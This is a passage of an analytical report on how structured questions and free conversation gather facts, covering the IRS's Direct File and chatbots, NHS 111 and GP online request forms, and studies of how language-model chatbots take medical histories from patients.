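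Some questions became unnecessary in 2025, when the program began importing wage statements that employers had already sent to the IRS. Of the taxpayers offered the import, 98% accepted. TIGTA analyzed 31,742 imported statements and found that the federal wages and withholding matched the IRS's copies. Users still had to fill in some boxes by hand, and the import missed corrections that employers made later.

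### Wrong facts and wrong calculations

Tax software can go wrong by collecting the wrong facts or by miscalculating from the right ones. The IRS's *Tax Logic Testing Strategy* (2023) makes a similar distinction for Direct File. "Completeness" means the program shows each user the right screens and collects the right information, given their earlier answers. "Correctness" means it works out their eligibility and tax properly.

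The engineers tested both with a few hundred scenarios, each a finished set of facts about one taxpayer. They also recorded the order of screens in each scenario so they would notice if a code change altered it. These tests cannot catch a user who sees the right question but misunderstands it, because someone has already entered every fact in the right place in each scenario.

Direct File's published accuracy rate also leaves out errors in what users enter. The IRS reported a "tax accuracy rate" of 100% for 2025 and 99.982% for the 2024 pilot, a shortfall of about 25 of the pilot's 140,803 accepted returns. The rate counts only software faults that turn accurate and honest answers into an inaccurate return. During the pilot, when Direct File could not yet handle retirement income, some taxpayers entered theirs as Social Security benefits, hoping that would work. Their returns were wrong,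 but the software had calculated correctly from what they entered, so these errors would not lower the rate.

Rejection rates are another partial measure of how well the questions work. The IRS automatically checks every electronic return and rejects those that fail, but a return can pass every check and still leave out a deduction the taxpayer never heard about. The IRS rejected 27% of Direct File submissions in the pilot and 12% in 2025, when, by the program's own account, it did better than every other do-it-yourself option. TIGTA identified 41 checks that Direct File could have run before letting people submit, but failures on those checks accounted for only 3,144 of more than 41,000 rejections. Some of the other rejections concerned identity, which taxpayers had to prove with a figure from the previous year's return.

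### Who used it, and what became of it

In the pilot, more than 3.3 million people started the eligibility checker, 423,450 logged in, and 140,803 filed returns that the IRS accepted, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. In 2025 the IRS estimated that 32 million people could use the program. About 751,000 registered, and the IRS accepted 296,531 returns.

In a survey, 94% of respondents described their experience with Direct File as "Excellent" or "Above Average". However, TIGTA found that 59% of those who registered in 2025 never submitted a return through the program, and managers did not survey people who had not finished. Some of those people had discovered partway through that Direct File did not cover their state or their kind of income. The ratings are good evidence that the interview suited people whose circumstances fitted it, but little evidence of how well it worked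 for everyone else.

In October 2025 the Treasury announced that the IRS would suspend Direct File, citing low participation, high costs and the burden on taxpayers compared with other free options. According to The Tax Adviser's *IRS ends Direct File, shifts focus to Free File upgrades*, the program had handled less than 0.5% of about 146 million returns and cost at least $41 million that year. Defenders blame the low participation on politics. Economic Security Project's *Direct File usage and cost levels* argues that the new administration largely stopped promoting the program and that news reports early in the season wrongly suggested it had already closed. If so, the low participation is poor evidence of how well the interview worked.

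Direct File remains closed, though *The Direct File Act of 2026* (Warren and Sherman, 2026) would bring it back. The fact graph is still used in the IRS's new Tax Withholding Estimator, released in March 2026, which helps people work out how much tax their employer should take from each paycheck. Intuit, the commercial market leader and maker of TurboTax, came to a similar design. It published a paper on its "Tax Knowledge Graph" in 2020, as Unplanned Obsolescence notes, but has apparently not released the code.

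### When the questions simplify the law

Direct File turned away people whose cases were too complicated for it. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky argue that the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, the menu of short interviews that includes the one on dependents, often does worse by giving such people a simple answer anyway. They call this "simplexity", which they define on the blog Procedurally Taxing as presenting complex law to the public as if it were simple, without simplifying the law itself. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025) presents their 2019–2023 research on such tools across the federal government.

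*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) illustrates guidance that errs in the taxpayer's favor with a recent graduate who has just started a job at a large company and asks the assistant whether the cost of an MBA would be deductible. MBAs have long been a hard case in tax law. Education that qualifies someone for a new trade is not deductible, even if it also improves the skills they already use, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an MBA qualifies someone for a new trade. An interview has to turn this test into questions with definite answers. Once the graduate has picked an answer, the program has no record that the matter was doubtful and can go on to give a confident conclusion.

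This is an error of law, because the graduate may have described the job and the degree accurately. More questions about the facts would not fix it unless the program could also report that the law is unclear. The graduate also bears most of the risk, since people misled by informal guidance have little legal recourse, as Cauble points out. Simplification can also make people overpay when the tool leaves out an exception that favors them. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, different types of taxpayers may also be treated unequally. A taxpayer who can pay an adviser is more likely to hear about the exception.

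Blank and Osofsky accept that simplexity has benefits, because it lets the IRS explain the law in terms more people can understand. Few people with a question about an MBA would read the regulations instead. A fair judgment of the assistant therefore depends on what people would do without it, such as ask an IRS employee.

During the 2025 filing season, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) sent its own staff, unannounced, to the IRS's walk-in centers to test the answers taxpayers get there. Employees must answer tax-law questions with a tool that leads them through a series of questions about the taxpayer. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026) reports that the visitors got wrong answers on 28 of the 61 visits where they received full assistance. On another 19 visits, employees such as front-desk greeters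 gave incomplete or inaccurate answers without working through the tool's questions. In total, 47 of the 80 visits produced unsatisfactory answers.

The visitors saw that employees did not always use the tool, and managers said some employees had tried to answer questions beyond their training. These findings weakly support a scripted interview. TIGTA did not assign some employees to use the tool and others to work without it, so nobody can tell from these visits how much it helps. TIGTA also judged answers against the tool. If the tool oversimplifies the law, an employee who repeats its mistake is counted as correct, so this kind of audit cannot rebut Blank and Osofsky's criticism.

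Twenty of the 28 wrong answers were to the same question. The visitor had recently married, learned that the IRS had used the spouse's last refund to pay an old tax debt, and wanted to know how to get their own share of the next refund. The official name for this is "injured spouse" relief, a term that someone describing the problem is unlikely to use. An employee has to recognize the problem to open the right interview, just as Dana has to choose from the assistant's menu. That may explain why so many of the errors were on this question, although TIGTA's staff may also have asked it more often than the other two.

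### The IRS's chatbots

The IRS counted 25 million sessions with chatbots and voice bots in the 2025 filing season, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most of the findings on their quality from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) are about a bot that helps people who owe tax or have not filed a return. TIGTA tested it in March 2025 by clicking through its menus and by typing into its search box (*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, 2026).

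The bot's menus worked much better than its search box. Of 206 paths through the menus, 29 (14%) needed improvement, for example because a link was broken or the bot offered a form without instructions. For 44 (83%) of the 53 terms typed into the search box, the bot either failed to recognize the term or gave an insufficient response. Typing "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced lines of computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

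The bot only matched what people typed to prepared topics, so these results aren't evidence against open conversation in general. It used no generative AI, and a current language model would easily recognize "debit card". The results do show that a text box adds little when the program behind it is still a menu. A user who types a question gets less guidance than one who clicks, because the menu shows what the bot can handle.

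The IRS knows little about whether its bots give people what they need. This bot ended with two questions about whether the information had helped, but officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. Other IRS surveys found that 80% of taxpayers considered the agency's chatbots unhelpful, according to a MeriTalk report citing the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS.

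A separate bot that answered questions about eligibility for Direct File appeared to do better, resolving 68% of more than 16,000 interactions without a live chat. TIGTA took this as a sign of effectiveness, but a person who left with a wrong answer and never asked for a human would also count as resolved. To measure whether such a bot gets the right facts from users, the IRS would have to test it with people whose circumstances were already known, as Conrad and Schober did with their interviewers.

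### Joining a chat to a tax engine

A chat can supplement a fixed interview or ask the questions itself. H&R Block, a tax preparation company, took the first approach with AI Tax Assist, which uses OpenAI's models to guide people who prepare their own returns (McKay, *H&R Block Announces AI Tax Filing Assistant*). Someone who doesn't understand the word "support" can ask about it in their own words and get a tailored explanation. But users have to ask for this help, and in the survey experiments, help on request left many misunderstandings uncorrected.

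In a closer combination, the chat would collect the facts and a program like the fact graph would identify what was still missing. Suppose Dana types, "Mum lives on her Social Security and I pay the hospital." The language model would record both facts, and the graph would list the others it needed, including any pension. The model could then ask for that figure and explain why it matters. The fixed list would still protect Dana from leaving out a required fact, and her remark would add the hospital bills, which no dependency question had asked about. If the graph included itemized deductions, the program could then point out the one she is missing.

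In this arrangement, the language model would do none of the arithmetic and apply little of the law, so its mistakes would mainly concern facts. It might take "lives on her Social Security" to mean that Dana's mother has no other income and record the pension as zero. The graph would then correctly calculate from that zero that Dana can claim her mother, and its proof that no further question could change the result would rest on a false answer. Showing Dana a summary to approve might not catch the mistake, given how readily people in Barari and colleagues' survey agreed with their chatbot. A safer design would let the model fill in only what the user had stated and make it ask for any figure that could change the result. It could also keep Dana's words next to each recorded fact, so that anyone checking the return could see whether she had left out the pension or the model had added the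 zero.

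## GP request forms in England: short free text or a long questionnaire

Medical scripts begin by checking for emergencies, even though few callers have one, because a caller with chest pain might get worse while answering other questions. A tax program can put its questions in whatever order saves the most time, since Dana's tax position doesn't get worse while she answers.

### How scripted triage works

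In England, people with an urgent problem can phone 111, the National Health Service (NHS) helpline. Most of the people who answer have no clinical training. To triage callers (decide how soon each needs care and who should provide it), they follow NHS Pathways, a set of linked scripts that half of England's ambulance services also use. The scripts support more than 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners in *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*.

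A call can go through three stages, as NHS Pathways' *How it works* explains:

1. The call handler checks for immediate danger, such as a patient who is unconscious, choking or having a fit. There are also quick routes for callers who say it is a stroke or a heart attack, because they are often right. A serious enough answer brings an ambulance and ends the questions.
2. The handler uses a picture of the body to find the script for the caller's main or worst symptom. Each answer determines the next question, and the questions run from more urgent possibilities to less urgent ones.
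3. If the call becomes too complex, a clinician takes over, using a part of the system that other staff can't open.

According to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, the script's questions continue until the handler reaches a symptom that they can't safely rule out. That symptom determines the "disposition", which is a type of service and a time frame for getting it, not a diagnosis. Someone with a headache should learn whether to go to hospital now or see a GP (a general practitioner, or family doctor) later, but may never learn the cause. The worst possibilities come first, so more questions usually mean a less serious problem, as the NHS tells users of 111 online, the website version.

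The question of whether the patient is conscious comes early because a delay could be fatal if the answer is no. The answer is nearly always yes, so the question would come late if the only aim were to ask as few questions as possible.

The script works only if the caller starts from the right symptom. 111 online covers about 120 topics but handles one symptom at a time, so people with several have to pick the one that bothers them most, which may not be the most dangerous. Someone with a sore shoulder and slight breathlessness might pick the shoulder, although the two together can be signs of a heart attack. On the phone, a handler who can't identify a main symptom should ask a clinician.

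*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* cites research by Lewis and colleagues on what callers did after triage. Of those told to look after themselves, 11% went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and hospitals admitted 37% of that group. That is about 4 in every 100 people given this advice, though some of them may have got worse after the call. Triage may also be too cautious, because fewer than 70% of callers referred to an ambulance or an emergency department ended up in one. This is weaker evidence, since those who ignored the advice may still have needed to go.

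Results also depend on who uses the script. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* found that clinical staff, who can combine the script with their own knowledge, gave more accurate advice about children than other call handlers did. Patients notice the difference too. In *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage*, one man described his call with a non-clinical handler as "tap, tap, tap. Now, next question". Another assumed that his clinician had set questions to ask, but said it felt like "two people having a conversation". *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance* found from recordings that call-takers on the 999 emergency line sometimes reword scripted either/or questions slightly to get a usable answer, while keeping to the topic, as the conversational survey interviewers do.

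### Two kinds of online form

Most GP practices in England also take requests through online forms, which they have had to offer since April 2020. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients submitted about 2.7 million forms in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. England has roughly 6,500 practices, so the 2025 figure means that somebody at each one has to find the urgent requests among 50 to 60 forms every working day.

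Ge, Chappell and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care*, studied practices that used one of two request forms. On the short form, patients describe the problem in free text and tick boxes to show who they are, whether the problem is new and whether they want a particular clinician. Staff read the request and decide what to do. The longer form mixes free text with branching multiple-choice questions. An algorithm flags urgent answers and may send the patient straight to 111 or an emergency department.

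Even the short form is a structured interview, since the questions are fixed and patients answer in their own words. Moschogianis, Darley and colleagues (2024), in *Patient experiences of an online consultation system*, describe another free-text form, Patchs, whose set questions cover the problem and the patient's ideas, concerns and expectations. Patients can therefore describe their goals as well as their circumstances. A longer questionnaire also includes a check for symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned.

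### Patient ratings of the two systems

Ge and colleagues used 287,194 responses to a 2022 national patient survey, covering 2,423 practices with the mixed form and 170 with the free-text form. They grouped practices by online requests per 1,000 patients, into high and low use for the free-text form and high, medium and low use for the mixed form. Only 79 free-text practices were high-use, compared with 666 mixed-form practices.

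| | Mixed form: low use | Mixed form: high use | Adjusted odds ratio | Free text: low use | Free text: high use | Adjusted odds ratio | All practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good overall experience | 75.5% | 68.8% | 0.80 | 72.7% | 78.2% | 1.23 | 72.4% |
| Good experience of making an appointment | 61.9% | 49.9% | 0.75 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 1.31 | 56.2% |
| Able to see or speak to preferred GP | 44.4% | 33.8% | 0.81 | 39.6% | 44.7% | 1.28 | 38.2% |
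| Sought advice or tried self-care first | 58.9% | 66.0% | 1.28 | 62.3% | 61.6% | 0.99 | 61.5% |

Higher use was associated with worse experiences at mixed-form practices and better experiences at free-text practices. The odds ratios compare high use with low use, adjusted for differences between practices, including staffing, patients and 2019 ratings.

These ratios compare odds, the number of patients with a good overall experience divided by the number without. Ge and colleagues describe the 0.80 as patients being 19.8% less likely to report a good experience, but the difference in percentage points is much smaller. At low-use mixed-form practices the odds are 75.5 to 24.5, or 3.08. Multiplying by 0.802 gives 2.47, which corresponds to 71.2% of patients, an adjusted difference of about 4 percentage points. The same calculation for free text gives a rise from 72.7% to about 76.6%.

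Ge and colleagues also compared practices serving different social groups. Practices with fewer White patients tend to get worse ratings, as do urban ones. Among practices using mixed forms, the gap in overall experience between those with the most and the fewest White patients was 2.7 points smaller at high-use practices than at low-use ones. Among practices using free-text forms, it was 6.4 points smaller. The gap between rural and urban practices was also smaller at high-use practices, by 4.3 points with mixed forms and 10.6 points with free text.

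The gaps narrowed with free text mainly because ratings were higher at practices that usually do badly, whereas they narrowed with the mixed form because ratings were lower, especially at practices that usually do well, which is not much of an improvement. The free-text system also had a wider age gap at high-use practices, by 7.0 points. Its results on ethnicity come from patients with little ethnic variety, since about 97% of patients at the typical high-use free-text practice were White.

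This evidence can't isolate the effect of the form. Practices using the free-text system were meant to put every request, including those made by phone or in person, into one queue and treat them all alike. Mixed-form practices varied, and some handled phone calls separately. A single queue could improve everyone's experience whatever the form. The survey didn't record who had used the form, so some patients who gave ratings may never have seen it. Practices also weren't randomly assigned to a system or to a level of use. Isolating the form's effect would require randomly assigning different forms to practices with the same workflow.

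The survey also measures whether patients were satisfied, and a patient can be satisfied with a practice that has missed something serious.

### The case for asking more questions

eConsult, a company that makes a long questionnaire, defends it on safety grounds in eConsult's *Too many questions?* The GPs behind it argue that patients don't know which symptoms matter, so closed questions are more likely to reveal a life-threatening condition. One of their questions asks people with a headache whether it feels like being "hit over the head with a baseball bat". eConsult credits that question with saving a 23-year-old man who had bleeding around the brain. It also argues that free text creates work for practices, which have to go back to patients for missing details.

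The reasoning is sound, and it also favored asking Dana about her mother's pension. The company's evidence is much weaker. The young man was already in a hospital emergency department when its system identified him, so his case doesn't show what a GP request form would have caught. eConsult also cites a survey of more than 250 GPs in which over a third worried about the safety of forms with only a free-text box, but their worry isn't evidence that these forms cause harm.

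Still, patient ratings can't refute the argument, because they could fall even if the question were well worth asking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 2,000 people who report a headache has this kind of bleed, and that half of them would mention the sudden, violent start without being asked. The question would then reveal a vital fact about one person in 4,000. The other 3,999 would see a longer form with an odd question about a baseball bat, and might rate it lower.

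Long questionnaires can also cause problems for staff. Darley, Coulson and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding How the Design and Implementation of Online Consultations Affect Primary Care*, reviewed 63 studies of online consultations. In 13 of them, multiple-choice questions increased the workload of both patients and staff. Staff had to follow up symptoms that had little to do with the request, and often had to contact patients anyway because the options left out necessary detail. Some patients also changed their answers to get what they wanted, such as an in-person appointment. That undermines the safety case for long questionnaires, because red-flag questions work only if people answer honestly, and someone who expects a truthful answer to send them to hospital might well tick "no".

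Seven studies in the review suggested that free text reduced staff workload and made patients safer, but the safety finding comes from what people said in qualitative research. Darley and colleagues found no quantitative evidence, in measures such as hospital admissions and deaths, that online consultations harmed patients, but this covers online forms in general and doesn't show which format is safer. Free text also has an interested party among the reviewers. Benjamin Brown is chief medical officer of Patchs Health, according to the 2024 study by Moschogianis and colleagues, which he co-wrote.

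The researchers interviewed 25 Patchs users for that study and analyzed 21,467 written comments. Most liked describing the problem in their own words, and some who had used multiple-choice forms called them restrictive and slow. They disagreed about safety. Some valued having everything in writing, while a minority worried that a GP could reach the wrong diagnosis because the patient had to supply all the key information. One man pointed out that a doctor who sees you about a big toe may notice another problem. The study didn't cover people who avoided the form.

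Some patients also found that their GP hadn't read the request before calling, and one said this put her off giving any detail. In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, Swedish staff also often only glanced at the reports from an AI-based questionnaire, and those who did read them were mainly interested in the patient's own description. This is a good argument for automatic flags, which could alert staff to a "yes" to the baseball-bat question even if they hadn't read the report.

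A few studies have measured the accuracy of structured questionnaires. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* compared a Finnish questionnaire's assessments with a nurse's judgment in 877 real cases. The questionnaire and the nurse agreed exactly on urgency in 53.7% of cases, though 97.6% of the questionnaire's assessments counted as safe. *Factors affecting nurses’ acceptance of a digital triage platform* reports that a Swedish questionnaire was 91% accurate on fictional cases modelled on mistakes in telephone triage. But fictional cases, like Direct File's test scenarios, can't show whether the questions get the facts from a patient. Neither result compares a questionnaire with free text.

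### Using AI to read free text

AI could add urgency flags to a short form without making it longer. Patchs's AI Triage feature looks for urgent and emergency cases in what patients write, flags them for staff and tells patients what to do, such as go to an emergency department. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), a trial registration, describes a comparison of at least 20 practices that get the feature with at least 20 that don't. The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that practices complete late. The register gives a completion date of April 2026 and lists no results. Brown leads the trial, and another investigator comes from Patchs Health, according to THIS Institute's *Using AI to help prioritise urgent GP care requests*.

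The trial should show whether flags help staff get to urgent requests sooner. It is less suited to finding emergencies that aren't apparent from the patient's text, because the outcome covers only requests that staff class as urgent or emergency. If someone with bleeding around the brain writes "bad headache since this morning", the AI has little to flag. Staff may class the request as routine, and it would then not count towards the main result.

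The obvious remedy is to read the free text first and then ask about whatever it leaves out. OneAdvanced says in *The future of GP access* that the AI Care Navigator, a Patchs product, checks for urgent problems while patients are writing and can follow up with a tailored clinical questionnaire. People with a headache could then get the baseball-bat question without everyone else having to work through a long form. OneAdvanced is describing its own product, and doesn't compare it with an ordinary questionnaire.

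Independent evidence is scarce. Alamoudi and colleagues, who include Brown, cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, 19 of them in emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care but used invented cases or interviews, so none tested AI triage on real patients' data in routine general practice. They warn that AI may underrate the urgency of symptoms when patients describe them in unfamiliar ways because of language or culture. Multiple-choice questions reduce that risk by giving everyone the same words, though patients can still misunderstand them.

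The NHS is going ahead with AI triage in its own app, although health leaders have questioned the evidence for it. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, that the AI would direct patients to GPs, pharmacies or emergency departments and reach 200,000 people in its first year.

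## Describing symptoms to a chatbot: led by the user or by set questions

People answer at least a few set questions when they fill in a GP request form, but someone who types "stomach pain after eating" into a general chatbot may give only the details they thought to mention, unless the chatbot's reply includes questions.

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well this works in a randomized trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems, such as gallstones or a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Most could consult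 one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

When the researchers gave the models a full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People chose it about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who used a model and the control group.

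The trial ran in 2024, and newer models have surpassed all three, so these percentages are a poor guide to how people would do with a chatbot today. The transcripts are still useful because they show where the conversations went wrong.

### Where the right answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points below their rate when given the full scenario. This was because users left out details or the models misread what they wrote. The rate was at least another 34 points lower in users' final answers, because users failed to include correct suggestions the models had made. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only about a third were correct, and users had little success identifying the correct ones.

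Better questions could have helped the chatbots suggest a relevant condition more often, but would not necessarily have made people more likely to adopt a correct suggestion. If better questions had raised the rate of correct suggestions from 69% to 94.9%, and people had still adopted them about half the time, around 48% of people would have named a relevant condition. That is only roughly the same as in the control group.

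Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave the model only part of the information it needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One user with the gallstones scenario didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The researchers had given users the facts in writing, mixed with details that didn't matter, and users had to guess which ones to pass on. Real patients also have to guess what to mention, but without a written summary.

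Two people with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistency, but only the person told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly. eConsult's baseball-bat question is meant to bring out this detail. The other symptoms were alarming enough that GPT-4o should have recommended emergency care anyway, but a question about how the headache started would have given it another chance to do so.

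The conversations had other problems besides missing facts. One model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another recommended calling part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", and got narrow answers. One user seems to have deliberately withheld information to test whether the model's suggestions were right.

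### Five ways to run the same interview

Unlike Bean's trial, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) varied how the chatbot questioned people, and its participants described their own symptoms. Google researchers ran the study through the Fitbit app in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot, which differed only in their instructions.

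| Version | What the instructions told the model to do |
|---|---|
| User-guided | Respond as it normally would, stay on health topics and give a list of possible conditions |
| Fixed questions | Get answers to eight standard questions |
| Flexible questions | Cover much the same topics in its own words, leaving out those that don't apply |
| Unscripted, with running guesses | Choose its own questions and list five possible causes at every turn |
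| Unscripted, with a final answer only | Choose its own questions and list five possible causes at the end |

The standard questions are those doctors learn to ask when taking a history. They cover where the symptoms are, when they began, how severe and frequent they are, what makes them better or worse, other medical conditions, risk factors such as family history, and the effect on daily life. In the four versions where the model led, it could ask at most two questions per turn, and the interview was meant to last about six turns, which allowed roughly 12 questions.

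13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The researchers asked them what a healthcare provider had diagnosed, both at the end and, if necessary, again two weeks later. They obtained a usable diagnosis and conversation from 1,228 people, whose conversations averaged 748 words but varied widely. Doctors checked 517 of these cases. They counted the chatbot as accurate if the reported diagnosis was among its top five diagnoses.

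Each of the four versions that led the questioning was significantly more accurate than the user-guided one. The two with standard questions had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 72.1% for the two unscripted versions, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.235). Breda and colleagues put the average advantage over the user-guided version at 27.57%. That implies the user-guided version was right about 47% of the time if the figure means percentage points, or about 59% if it means a relative improvement. Either way, accuracy differed much more between the versions that led the questioning and the user-guided one than between the scripted and unscripted versions.

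This suggests that asking questions at all matters more than following a script, but standard questions may still add something. If the 517 cases were split evenly among the five versions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favor of unscripted questioning to about 14 points in favor of standard questions. The study therefore can't rule out a 10-point benefit from standard questions, which would be well worth having.

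Even in the fixed version, the model had instructions to keep the discussion conversational, skip anything the person had already answered and ask for more when an answer lacked detail. Both versions were closer to Taylor's librarians, with their five standing topics, than to a 111 call handler working through a script. The model was free to follow up in every version where it led the questioning, so the study mainly tests whether it helps for an author to choose the topics in advance.

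A question that catches a rare emergency would hardly change average accuracy, just as it would hardly change patients' ratings of GP forms. If a fixed question changed the outcome for one person in 500, the 517 cases would include about one such person.

The advantage of asking might be smaller than it looks. The researchers told the other four versions to list five diagnoses but didn't tell the user-guided version how many to give, and a shorter list has fewer chances to include the right one. The results also leave out people who gave up, and only around a third of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation. If long interviews drove away impatient people, their leaving would not lower the interviews' measured accuracy. However, the researchers also excluded conversations with too little information to support any diagnosis, which may have removed more of the user-guided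 conversations and made that version look better than it was.

When the researchers gave the same transcripts to newer Gemini models, accuracy improved only slightly. This also suggests that the information mattered more than the reasoning, since a better model can't do much with facts that nobody mentioned. It doesn't show how newer models would have done as interviewers, because they had to work with the questions Gemini 2.0 Flash had asked.

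The study's headline result, that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than the doctors', is less informative about interviewing because the doctors read the chatbot's transcripts and couldn't ask questions themselves. Breda and Sunshine (2026), in a blog post also called *SymptomAI*, acknowledge that doctors might have drawn out different information if they had led the interview.

Breda and colleagues also had Gemini diagnose 1,509 people from a general survey panel who had answered a written questionnaire. According to the paper's tables, the person's diagnosis was among Gemini's top five for 77.7% of the panel, compared with 72.6% of the Fitbit users (the text swaps the two figures). The questionnaire may not explain the higher figure, because everyone on the panel already had a diagnosis when they described their symptoms. The survey asked them to think back to when they didn't know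 what was wrong, which is hard to do. Someone who knows they had gallstones is likely to remember that the pain came after meals.

### Advice before questions

Breda and colleagues write that all major consumer chatbots are user-guided, meaning nothing makes them gather more information before they suggest a diagnosis. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, found that these chatbots often ask questions, but only after giving advice.

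A study in July 2026 tested three models, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as consumers use them. Its four cases begin with a vague message and turn out to be potentially serious. In one, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The patient later mentions taking insulin for diabetes, skipping a dose, having stomach pain and breathing strangely. Together these details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication that needs urgent treatment.

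With no special instructions, the models gave self-care advice in 9 of their 12 first replies, before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 also asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, so advice and questions often came in the same message. Giving advice this early matters because someone who feels terrible may read that they should sip water and eat toast, decide it is food poisoning and close the chat. The exception was a patient who wrote "chest hurt". All three models opened with emergency warnings and questions, presumably because chest pain sounds more dangerous than vomiting.

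Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the assessment of urgency before giving any advice. With this instruction, all 12 first replies asked at least three relevant questions, and none gave self-care advice.

The instruction didn't make the models ask the right questions, though. In further runs, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when the model asked about them. The models learned of one patient's diabetes by asking in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Otherwise, it came out only when the patient mentioned skipped insulin, at a point the researchers had fixed in advance. The models did better with a patient who had a sore calf. In all six runs, they learned about a recent long car ride, which raises the risk of a blood clot.

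Once the models learned about the skipped insulin, they recognized the danger and told the patient to get help, so they didn't lack medical knowledge. A model working through SymptomAI's fixed list would probably have found out, because the list included a question about active medical conditions, with diabetes as the first example. A person who thinks they have food poisoning has as little reason to mention diabetes as Dana had to mention her mother's pension.

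This is the best evidence here for putting a few fixed questions into an otherwise free conversation, but there is little of it. The researchers ran each case only once per model and condition, and the diabetes result rests on six conversations. They also didn't test a version with a fixed question about existing conditions, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

### History that patients don't volunteer

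Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) measured coverage on a larger scale in *ELICITED*, using simulated patients built from the records of 4,041 emergency-department visits. A language model played the triage clinician. It could see some basic information, such as the patient's pulse and blood pressure, and had ten rounds of questions to find out the rest.

| Model | All facts the patient could report, after 6 rounds | All facts, after 10 rounds | Medical history and medication, after 10 rounds |
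|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 53.7% | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.9% | 63.9% | 50.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 53.9% | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.9% | 67.7% | 55.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 52.7% | 58.1% | 43.1% |

After six rounds, all 11 models in the study had coverage within about a point of one another. They seem to have asked similar, obvious questions, mostly about the main complaint, pain and the details of the symptoms. Their coverage diverged only in later rounds, when it was less clear what to ask next. Models that combined specific questions about symptoms with open-ended ones tended to finish with higher coverage. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the open-ended questions caused this, but it is plausible, because an open question can bring out something the model would not have asked about.

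Even the best models missed more than 40% of the facts about medical history and medication. Patients had over seven recorded facts about medication on average, though, and many would have been irrelevant to a triage decision. In the benchmark's own sample conversations, ten rounds brought out 66% of all facts but 86% of those labelled important for triage. Still, Hua's models failed to ask about diabetes, which belongs to the same category of medical history and medication.

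In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave simulated patients the same medical facts but different personalities, and scored how much of the appropriate history each of 20 models covered. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and their scores ranged from about 40 to 62 out of 100.

Every model covered more questions with a well-informed patient who volunteered information than with a private, hurried one who knew little about medicine. The average gap was 7 points for questions covered and 16 points for facts obtained. So the models didn't fully make up for a patient's reluctance to share information by asking more.

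Deng and colleagues separately scored how well each model did what the patient asked, such as explaining a term or getting to the point. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 for this but only 41 for covering the history. In one case, a reserved patient wanted to concentrate on next steps, and the model did so. It got full marks for responsiveness but covered only 27% of the history it should have. With a more forthcoming patient who had the same illness, it covered 69%. A patient would probably have been pleased with either conversation.

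General ability doesn't seem to determine how well a model takes a history. MiniMax M3 had the highest score for history-taking in Deng and colleagues' study but the lowest average across all the tasks they scored. GPT-6 Sol did worse at history-taking than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 57. MedGemma, a small medical model, did slightly better than GPT-5.6 in Zhu's test. The next generation of models won't necessarily ask better questions just because it knows more medicine. How readily a model asks questions probably depends more on how its developers trained and instructed it, and Hua's short instruction shows how easily this behavior can change.

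### Simulated patients and real ones

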